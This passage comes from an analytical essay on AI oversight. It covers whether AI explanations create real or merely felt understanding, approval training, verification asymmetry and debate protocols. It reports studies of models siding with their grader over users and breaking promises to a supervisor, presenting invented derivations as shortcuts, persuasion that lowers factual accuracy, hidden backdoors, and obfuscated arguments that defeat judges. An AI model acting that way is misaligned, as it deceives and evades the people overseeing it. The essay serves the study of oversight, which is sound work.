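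In the last task, the researchers corrupted some of the input data so that the forecasts were unreliable. Explanations halved the share of these forecasts that the judges flagged, from 30% to 15%. Lukassen and colleagues call this false reassurance. However, the judges also flagged fewer of the normal forecasts, 1.7% instead of 5%, so they may simply have become more trusting of everything. A standard way to check is to calculate

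d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of bad forecasts that the judges flag, F is the share of good ones that they flag by mistake, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the judges are better at telling good forecasts from bad ones. It comes to 1.12 without explanations and 1.09 with them, which is practically no change.

So the explanations seem to have made the judges more lenient without making them worse at telling good forecasts from bad ones. That would still be a problem for a company that relied on their verdicts, because the share of bad forecasts they approved rose from 70% to 85%. A stricter threshold for approval might fix much of the problem, but it wouldn't have been enough in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, where people's verdicts became less accurate overall.

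Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, reached a much more favourable result by measuring only what people felt. They showed 128 people seven charts of the kind researchers use to explain AI predictions, with and without an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanation, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose by 0.26. The rise in felt understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust.

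The explanations may really have helped, especially since some of the charts are hard to read. But the participants never had to predict anything or find an error, so the study can't distinguish comprehension from manufactured comprehension. GPT-5.6 Sol was also instructed to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. Its explanation of a possibly faulty circuit board ended with the statistic that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That statistic is a reason to trust the charts in general, but it doesn't help anyone understand what is wrong with the board.

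### Tests that ratings can't inflate

Performance tests don't fully measure understanding, but they avoid the main problem with ratings, because people can't improve their scores just by feeling that they understand. The turbine manufacturer could have its engineers predict how the blade will behave in new conditions, look for planted flaws, or solve a related design problem without the AI system. It could also give some of them a placebo explanation.

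People can make good predictions from what they already know. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, had 42 people predict bicycle rentals with help from a deliberately weakened model and charts explaining how it worked. On average, the participants were off by 99 rentals and the model by 121. But the model had learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds, which people might correct using common sense. The researchers therefore also asked multiple-choice questions about the model. Participants got 48% right on how it behaved (guessing would give 20%) and 33% right on where it went wrong (guessing would give 17%). In these preliminary results, a chatbot that answered questions about the charts was no better than a fixed page of guidance.

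Looking for planted errors is closest to what an overseer has to do. It is also a stricter version of the task that Kirchner and colleagues' contractors did, judging solutions under time limits, because the experimenter can choose errors that require real understanding to catch. The planted errors may still be easier to catch than the ones that matter. If training has favoured flaws that people overlook, an engineer who catches every flaw a colleague planted may miss the AI system's own. Engineers who know about the test may also look harder than usual. The test also has to include sound designs and count false alarms, because an engineer who rejects every design will catch every flaw.

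A good score on related problems is weak evidence of understanding if the AI system is still available to help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, participants solved fraction problems, about half of them with access to GPT-5, which already had the answers. These participants solved more problems than the others until the researchers took the assistant away. On the last three problems, they got 71% right, while people who had never had the assistant got 77%. An earlier experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its rules for excluding weak participants may have exaggerated it.

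In the larger experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers later scored 65%, and those who had asked for hints scored 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't prove that hints are harmless. In the earlier experiment, some of the difference in scores may come from giving up, because people who had lost the assistant skipped 20% of the final problems and the others skipped 11%. The test might also be too hard for the turbine engineers. Someone can know enough to check a blade without being able to design another, and a company that demanded both would overstate the legibility tax.

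If engineers do as well with an explanation of some other blade as with the real one, the real one hasn't taught them anything specific about this blade. The comparison has to use performance rather than ratings, because an invented explanation that mentions the right channels would probably be rated higher than an irrelevant one. A placebo that is obviously about another blade controls only for the presence of text, and it may teach some general facts about cooling. A fluent but wrong explanation of the same blade would be a stricter control. If the engineers predicted the blade's behaviour equally well with that, the real explanation's higher ratings would not reflect better comprehension.

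### Explanations that taught people something

People can learn from a system that is better than they are. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) showed this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became stronger than any human player. The researchers searched its internal activity for patterns that separated the moves it chose from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

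They then kept only the concepts that they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that hadn't yet learned them. They trained this student on example positions and checked whether its moves in new positions matched the full program's. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the researchers dropped about a quarter of the rest because those didn't seem new to human chess.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's moves and 24 of 51 afterward, a rise from 25% to 47%. The largest individual gain was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

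Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The study had only four participants and no control group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for strange moves, although players at that level already do so.

The method is nearly the opposite of approval training, because the researchers selected concepts by what a student could do after learning them. The grandmasters also saw only moves, with no verbal explanation that could have persuaded them. But the result applies only to the small share of concepts that passed the selection. AlphaZero might play worse if it could use only concepts that people can learn, and the experiment didn't measure that legibility tax.

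Guidance in words can also raise demonstrated understanding. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi tested how well 316 people understood two kinds of chart explaining an AI model's decisions on credit card limits. Some participants could question an assistant. When they asked for something the chart couldn't show, the assistant said so, explained why, and showed them another chart that could. Everyone then answered ten questions without the assistant. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

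Average scores rose from 49.3% to 76.0% for one kind of chart and from 40.1% to 72.0% for the other, but participants' ratings of how easy the charts were to understand didn't change significantly. An experimenter who relied on those ratings would have missed a large improvement, so felt understanding can fail to reflect real gains as well as exaggerate how much people understand.

Some of the gain may come from the design of the test. A person who answered "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60%, higher than either group scored without the assistant. The assistant taught people when to give that answer, and some may have started giving it too readily. But scores also rose on the questions that people could answer from the charts, from 67.6% to 80.4% for one kind of chart, and giving "cannot tell" indiscriminately would have lowered those scores. Participants with the assistant also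 spent about six minutes longer on the study, so the extra time may have helped.

### Which of the explanations were trained on approval

Most of these explanations did not involve approval training. Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated what they already knew. Cruz and Lombrozo used scientific explanations with and without jargon. In Baer and colleagues' study, a program placed the coloured bands, and AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games. These studies show that felt understanding can be misleading, but they can't show that approval training makes it more misleading.

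Three separate teams, led by Lukassen, Truss and Xuan, used text from language models. Lukassen and colleagues note that GPT-4o had gone through approval training. But none of the three teams compared a model's explanations before and after such training, so they couldn't determine whether it caused any of the effects. Wen and colleagues made that comparison, but only for people's verdicts.

Approval training may widen the gap. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that language models could learn that people like jargon and add it by default, although they didn't test this. Xuan and colleagues also tried a simpler assistant that only told people what a chart couldn't show, without offering another chart. For one kind of chart, it raised scores from 49.3% to 61.5%, but its users rated the chart's level of detail as less sufficient than people without an assistant did. Using that rating as a reward would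 have trained the assistant not to mention the chart's limits. The full assistant, which also answered people's questions, avoided this conflict. Its users learned the most and gave better ratings than users of the simpler one.

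## Whether the error grows as AI passes human expertise

According to premise 3, the gap between approval and comprehension widens as AI systems become more expert than the people who review them. Testing this premise requires comparing successive generations of models.

The error may grow as AI passes human expertise because reviewers lose the ability to check the work independently. An engineer who can calculate how hot a turbine blade will get can compare the result with the AI system's figure. Once the cooling channels are too complicated for that calculation, the engineer can judge the design only by the system's explanation, and a flawed design with a good explanation may win approval about as often as a sound one. A more capable system is probably also better at predicting what engineers will find convincing.

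Training would suffer too, because a model trained on approval gains from being right only if raters approve right work more often than wrong work. If raters approve 90% of sound designs and 30% of flawed ones, being right raises the chance of approval by 60 percentage points. If they approve 80% of flawed designs instead, being right adds only 10 points, and the model may gain more from improving its explanations.

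### Errors that are harder to catch

The clearest evidence that the error grows comes from AI reviewers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems with known answers, then had each model judge solutions from all 15 without seeing the answers. On mathematics problems that every model had got wrong at least once, one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Being right could therefore raise a solution's chance of approval by at most 68 percentage points for the weaker model and 17 for the stronger one, even if this judge accepted every right solution.

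Weak models tended to contradict themselves, which made their errors easier to catch. Strong models more often made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. For this experiment, the researchers did not train any model to win human approval, so errors may become harder to catch simply because models reason better.

Harder problems made the judges reject more correct solutions, but didn't consistently make them accept more wrong ones. The judges often solved a problem themselves and compared answers, so they sometimes rejected a correct solution because their own was wrong. A legibility test with such reviewers would be too harsh on hard problems, so it would overstate the legibility tax. Reviewers who can't work out the right answer themselves therefore aren't necessarily more lenient.

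Length may also explain part of the trend. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical answers, an AI error detector caught fewer errors in longer answers. Length accounted for roughly 35% to 43% of the difference between the models that wrote them. A company could address that part by limiting the length of explanations.

There is less evidence about human reviewers. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged AI solutions to problems about digital circuits. On seven of the questions, they labelled a wrong solution as correct in 68% of their judgements. This figure doesn't show whether students made the error more often with stronger models.

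### Fewer errors and better explanations

Stronger models also make fewer errors. If the Llama model were right half the time, the judge would approve 16 wrong solutions in every 100. The judge would approve more wrong solutions from the Qwen model only if that model were right less than about 81% of the time. A manufacturer that just wants fewer flawed blades could therefore be better off with the stronger system, even though its engineers would catch a much smaller share of the flaws.

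Whether this answers the argument depends on why the company requires legibility. A more accurate system may make up for weaker checking if the goal is to reduce ordinary mistakes, but the share of flaws that engineers catch matters more if the goal is to catch a rare disaster or deliberate sabotage. A company that still relied on the 68% catch rate after switching to the stronger model would have a b of 0.51.

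Stronger models might also explain themselves better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, which answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. Five other AI models then predicted what each model would answer for a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The researchers calculated

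(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered. It was positive for all 18 models, ranging from 11% to 37%.

An explanation counted as highly misleading if all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading it. About 15% of explanations from the smallest model were highly misleading, compared with about 7% from frontier models. But beyond a modest level of capability, there was no clear trend. The rate was lower for Claude Opus 4.5 (6.4%) than for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (8.8%), but higher for Gemini 3 Pro (7.8%) than for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash (5.8%).

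This is fairly good evidence that explanations don't automatically become more misleading as models improve. But the questions were simple, the predictors were AI models, and nobody measured approval. If people liked the newer explanations much more, the gap could have grown even though the explanations were no more misleading.

### Size, training and persuasion

Research on political persuasion has much more data on people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. A language model tried to persuade participants of a position on a political issue, and they rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared participants' views with a control group's and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

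To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same generic chat training. Each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model raised its persuasive effect by 1.83 points, and the larger models' claims were also more accurate. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size had no reliable effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.50 points, which is more than they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The more persuasive version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

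The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This is close to choosing the most approved of 16 explanations, except that replies were selected for changing opinions. In open models, this selection raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. In company-trained models, it raised persuasion by only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less. If explanations behave the same way, selection might inflate approval less in stronger models, contrary to premise 3.

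The most persuasive models made many factual claims in their conversations. False claims seem to have been a by-product, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, conversations averaged 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That implies about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

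This could happen with technical explanations too, because engineers with an hour can check five claims about a turbine blade more carefully than 22. The persuasion scores themselves are much less relevant, because the participants were giving opinions rather than looking for errors, and the models were told to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now better than even elite debaters at changing people's minds, but being able to win a political argument doesn't necessarily enable a model to hide a flaw in a turbine blade.

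### Siding with the grader

A model's knowledge of what convinces reviewers affects its explanations only if the model acts on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do what they believe their grader wants. The test used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training.

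The researchers fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. For example, one copy learned that an automated code grader preferred single quotation marks while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If both copies followed the grader, they would write code in different styles. The documents had to describe conflicting preferences because a model trained only on the grader's preference might generalize it to everyone else.

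On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. An early version broke it 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

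These results come from one training run, and the increase was smaller or uncertain on two of the four main coding evaluations. The experiment also shows a growing tendency to please a grader, rather than a growing ability to fool one. It did not test whether this tendency extends to human raters. If it does, later models should behave more like the human simulator and less like the direct translator. Højmark and colleagues suspect the main cause is training on outcomes. If so, developers can't remove the tendency just by replacing human raters with automated graders.

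### What weaker models can use

Reasoning can also become less useful to weaker readers without becoming more convincing. When Roytburg and colleagues compared 12 models, the more accurate models tended to help weaker ones less. The same was true within the pairs of models from the GPT-OSS, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, although the models in each pair were only one or two places apart in the ranking. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception to the overall pattern, ranking joint third for accuracy and third for helpfulness.

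The researchers also asked weak models to judge whether mathematical reasoning was correct. They scored the weak models from 0 to 1, combining the share of errors caught with the share of flagged errors that were real. On reasoning by GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, the weak models scored 0.83 when the researchers had planted the errors and 0.47 when the errors were GPT-OSS-120B's own. On reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. The models' own errors came from harder problems, which may explain some of the drop, but the result still supports the earlier warning that planted flaws may be easier to catch than a system's own.

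Scores from two open reward models were almost unrelated to how much a piece of correct reasoning helped weaker models, so choosing reasoning by those scores would have done little for a weaker reader. But the study used small models as readers and tested raw reasoning instead of explanations written for people. Its results suggest that comprehension could fall as models improve, but the study did not measure whether human approval would rise.

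### Right answers with invented derivations

If developers rewarded only answers that a program can check, instead of rewarding approval, they would remove the cause that premise 2 describes, but explanations could still mislead. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied solutions in which a model guesses, searches for or remembers an answer to a problem that calls for a derivation. Experts with PhDs labeled 300 solutions, and the researchers then used a panel of AI judges to look for such shortcuts in 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

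Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a particularly difficult test. One model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. When it got stuck, it recalled that the answer was a parabola and added a two-line justification. Another model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, although the number equals 23² × 1867. The AI judge accepted the claim, but an expert found the error by doing the arithmetic.

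An AI system could design a turbine blade in the same way. It might simulate 10,000 cooling-channel patterns, keep the one that left the blade coolest, and write an explanation that derives the pattern from the physics of heat flow. The blade would work, but the explanation might not help the engineers predict when the blade would fail.

Training on checkable answers rewards shortcuts. Suppose a right answer scores 1, whether it comes from a valid proof or a lucky guess, and anything else scores 0. A model that can't find a derivation scores 0 if it says so, but a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average. The model can produce something that looks like a derivation even without any reward for convincing people, because it was trained on a great deal of human writing that puts a derivation before the answer, and prompts usually ask for one.

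Ren and colleagues offer this incentive as a conjecture and haven't tested it by training models with different rewards. It fits the finding by Yu and colleagues that rewarding only correct answers often made the written reasoning less sufficient. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes another way such a style could spread. In a simulated training run, an unrewarded trait became more common when it was correlated with a rewarded quality. Text that looks like a derivation could spread this way if it tends to accompany correct answers. Stopping approval training wouldn't prevent either process, and could make the problem worse if careful raters had been penalizing invented derivations.

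Newer models mostly take fewer shortcuts. On a smaller set of problems, the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% over three versions of Gemini. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between versions 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for version 4.8. But when a stronger model does take a shortcut, it is more likely to get the right answer. The results on the full set of hard problems show why this matters:

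| Model | Solutions with shortcuts | Accuracy | Accuracy without shortcuts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% | 4.4 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.7% | 19.6% | 15.8% | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.0% | 48.1% | 38.0% | 10.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.3% | 15.5% | 11.0% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.7% | 45.7% | 34.8% | 10.9 points |

A company that accepted every right answer with a plausible derivation might find no legibility tax for any of these models. If it rejected the answers that relied on shortcuts, it would lose about 4 points of accuracy with GPT-5.2 and 10 with GPT-5.5. But the share of right answers that relied on shortcuts hardly changed, at 19% for GPT-5.2 and 21% for GPT-5.5, and for DeepSeek it fell from 29% to 24%.

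Some of those answers might have had valid derivations if the models had tried to find them. Ren and colleagues tested this by forbidding three models to use shortcuts and letting them say when they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were both right and free of detected shortcuts also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%, instead of rising to offset the loss. On some competition problems, though, milder instructions led to more valid derivations, so the models could do better on those when asked.

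The judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed, often because they would have had to redo the work to notice them. The apparent improvement in newer models could therefore mean that they take fewer shortcuts or that they disguise them better.

### A falling tax or a growing error

A measured tax that falls with each new AI system is ambiguous in the same way. In the invented example of two models, the measured tax halved while the true tax rose.

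To tell whether the true tax is falling or the error is growing, a company could use the same standard and the same kind of reviewers for every generation of AI systems, and have people with more expertise judge the same work. It would also record what share of the systems' own flaws the reviewers expect to catch and what share they actually catch.

| What the company measures | If the true tax is falling | If the error is growing |
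|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws that reviewers expect to catch | Steady | Steady or rising |
| Share of flaws that they do catch | Steady | Falling |
| Tax when the less expert reviewers judge legibility | Falling | Falling |
| Tax when the experts judge legibility | Falling | Steady or rising |

Both could happen at once. The tax according to the experts would then fall, but more slowly than the tax according to the other reviewers. To attribute the difference to approval training, the company would also have to give every generation the same approval training, or compare each system with a version without it.

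None of these studies provides such a dataset. Zhou and colleagues measured how often judges catch errors from weaker and stronger models, but the judges were AI models and there was no legibility requirement. Hackenburg and colleagues held training constant while varying model size, but measured opinions. Ren and colleagues tracked successive versions of several model families and estimated how much accuracy depends on shortcuts, but didn't ask less expert people which derivations they would approve.

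Researchers could start by showing the 300 expert-labelled solutions to undergraduates in the same subjects and recording which derivations the students accept and how sure they are. All 300 come from three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so experts would also have to label solutions from older and newer versions before anyone could plot a trend.

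## When checking is easier than producing

A persuasive explanation can distort a legibility test only if reviewers rely on it. If they can check the work itself with far less effort than it took to produce, the explanation's persuasiveness has little effect on their judgment. The error b is then close to zero, and a low measured tax probably means a low true tax.

Factoring is the standard example of this verification asymmetry. Suppose someone needs two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 1,022,117. They could try dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would succeed on the 169th attempt, with 1,009. But anyone given the proposed answer, 1,009 × 1,013, can check it with one multiplication. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that for two primes of 1,000 digits each, the check still takes a split second, while finding the primes from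 their product is practically impossible.

Multiplying the factors would give the same result whether the AI system supplied a brilliant explanation, a false one or none at all. A company that accepted only factors its staff had confirmed would lose nothing, so its measured tax of zero would be correct.

### How far the asymmetry extends

Jan Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. People can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play and compare phones they couldn't build. Leike's example from academic research is closer to the work AI companies want to delegate. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

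That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. Two committees can also agree because both missed the same well-presented mistake.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The tasks best suited to such training have an objectively right answer and a check that takes seconds, works on many solutions at once, tracks quality closely and can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. People can often make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance.

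Wei adds that nearly all popular benchmarks have most of these properties. Much of the evidence on the legibility tax comes from mathematics problems with known answers. A low tax on these problems may be real but not carry over to work without known answers.

Some tasks are as hard to check as to produce, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. In an extreme case, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

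A reviewer can avoid that last difficulty by rejecting any program that doesn't obviously stop. This policy is sensible, but it is a legibility requirement, and its legibility tax is the loss of the good programs the reviewer rejects. Easy checking makes the measured tax accurate, but the tax may still be large.

John Wentworth rejects the general claim in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). Wentworth expects that research into almost any object at home, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, would reveal flaws well worth paying to fix but which buyers don't notice. Manufacturers then have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects delegated AI safety research to go wrong in the same way, because the people who delegate it don't know what to look for.

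This is an impression of household goods, not a survey. One reader replied that buyers only need a product that improves their lives, not the best possible one. That reply is convincing for refrigerators, where an overlooked flaw usually does little harm, but less so for turbine blades, where a single one can destroy the engine.

Selection by reviewers makes such flaws more likely. In the discussion of Leike's earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a critic objected that rewarding research for looking promising to reviewers also rewards research that fools them. Leike accepts part of this in the later essay. For example, someone can plant a backdoor in an AI model just by controlling the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick would miss the backdoor. So low-effort checks that catch ordinary mistakes may miss mistakes selected to pass those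 checks, such as the ones Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover learned to write.

A second model could help reviewers with flaws they don't know how to find. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike suggests having such a model point out possible bugs, since confirming a bug is much easier than finding one.

### Questions and opponents

A weak checker can often verify more by asking questions than by reading, which is the idea behind interactive proofs. Suppose an AI system claims that two metal samples are different alloys, although they look identical to the engineer. The engineer secretly tosses a coin to choose one, shows it to the system and asks which it is. If the samples differ and the system can tell them apart, it will always be right. If they are the same alloy and have no distinguishing marks, it can only guess, and its chance of getting 20 answers right in a row is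 about one in a million.

The engineer doesn't have to trust the system. After 20 right answers, the engineer can be almost certain that the alloys differ, but still doesn't know how.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one model gives an answer, another tries to expose its flaws, and a person or weaker model decides who is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large software change. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The model that wrote the code defends it by tracing the function step by step. The critic then disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the coding model cites the library's documentation. Finally, the critic claims that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can settle that by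 looking up the version, without reading the rest of the code.

Narrowing a dispute this way takes few rounds. If a computation has a million steps and the critic can always tell which half contains the error, 20 rounds reduce the dispute to a single step.

### Debate with human judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from AI advisers. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers and cited sources. In others, one copy argued for a randomly chosen answer.

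In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with 507 people and Claude Opus 4.5. The claims concerned scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and roughly half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

| Study | Help from AI | Right before | Right after |
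|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The single adviser resembles an AI system that defends its own design. Judging by Rahman and colleagues' session counts, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 39% to 63% when the adviser argued for the wrong answer. In the debates, where one debater always argued for the wrong answer, wrong verdicts fell from 37% to 30%.

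The 16-point gain that Carro and colleagues found needs more caution, because guessing could account for a little over half of it. Their participants started below 50%, so a debate that merely made them unsure enough to guess would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. Another group, which later discussed the claims together, rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading a debate. This gain can't come from guessing, but it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

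Debate was more reliable when people were sure of their verdicts. People reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 in 28% of their verdicts, and 75% of those were right. A company that accepted only those verdicts would lose a good deal of sound work, and one in four of the verdicts it accepted would still be wrong.

Neither team trained its debaters to win over human judges, so these experiments show how people cope with prompted persuasion. Approval training could produce more effective persuasion. In the closest test of such training, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdict as the reward. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less accurate as training went on. With a critic trained at the same time, they stayed accurate for much longer. The Gemini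 model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when it was trained on the true answers.

But a critic can also mislead the judge. In early runs, the critic's critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they note that the limit also rules out more detailed points that might help.

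The judge also has to check the critic's claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger AI debaters with weaker AI judges on programming and logic puzzles. In three of the five pairs, adding a critic reduced the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate didn't help in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge tended to summarize the objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the turbine company should at least find out whether its engineers test a critic's objections or just compare one fluent text with another.

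### Flaws that nobody can locate

Early theoretical work on debate showed that a judge with limited computing power could reach the right answer on problems whose full solutions are too long to read. But the proofs assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw in a false argument.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found that this assumption matters in practice. In their experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The method works roughly as follows:

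1. Start with the answer to defend, for example that a blade won't crack.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports the answer.
4. Repeat this many times.

If the answer is wrong, some of the claims are almost certainly false. With ten independent claims, each as likely to be true as false, the chance that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024. The false claims make the wrong answer easy to defend, but the dishonest debater doesn't know which claims are false and so can't reveal them. Even an honest debater who knows the conclusion is wrong may be able to say only that any given step has a small chance of being false.

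Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge has to choose between two 1,000-step arguments, an honest one and an obfuscated one with a single false step. A judge who checked ten random steps in each would find the flaw 1% of the time and otherwise see only true steps. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 950 steps in each, and the debate is meant to spare the judge that work.

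Factoring shows how both sides of a debate can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Quick tests can establish that a huge number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime because it has no prime factors below some value X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of those claims is false. But if the opponent could always tell which one as the debater kept splitting the range, the opponent could factor the number.

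Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the argument looked so unlike an honest one. They were more worried about ordinary physics questions, such as one about icebergs. They believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, and they found no general way to distinguish these from honest arguments. The honest arguments were also long, and a single mistake could make them fail. Two of them had about 30 steps each when less than half of the argument had been written out.

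It may not be possible to write out the whole argument for the judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation can be short for an AI system but far too long to produce in a form people can judge.

Some long arguments are safe to check by sampling because a few false steps don't make them fail. If a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are false, checking 30 random steps of a failed argument has about a 96% chance of finding a false one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to sample, and that many important decisions don't depend on either kind.

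### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns each claim a probability. The prover chooses one claim to debate further and can earn a reward by correctly predicting whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach a question a person can judge directly.

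Suppose an argument rests on ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can win by being suitably unsure, giving each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover earns little. If the prover hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the error is only about 1 point.

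The guarantee depends on how easily small errors could overturn the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works and the conclusion is that most studies find this, ρ is 4. If an argument has ten steps that must all be true, ρ is 10, because an error in one randomly chosen step gives each step a 10% chance of being wrong and always overturns the conclusion.

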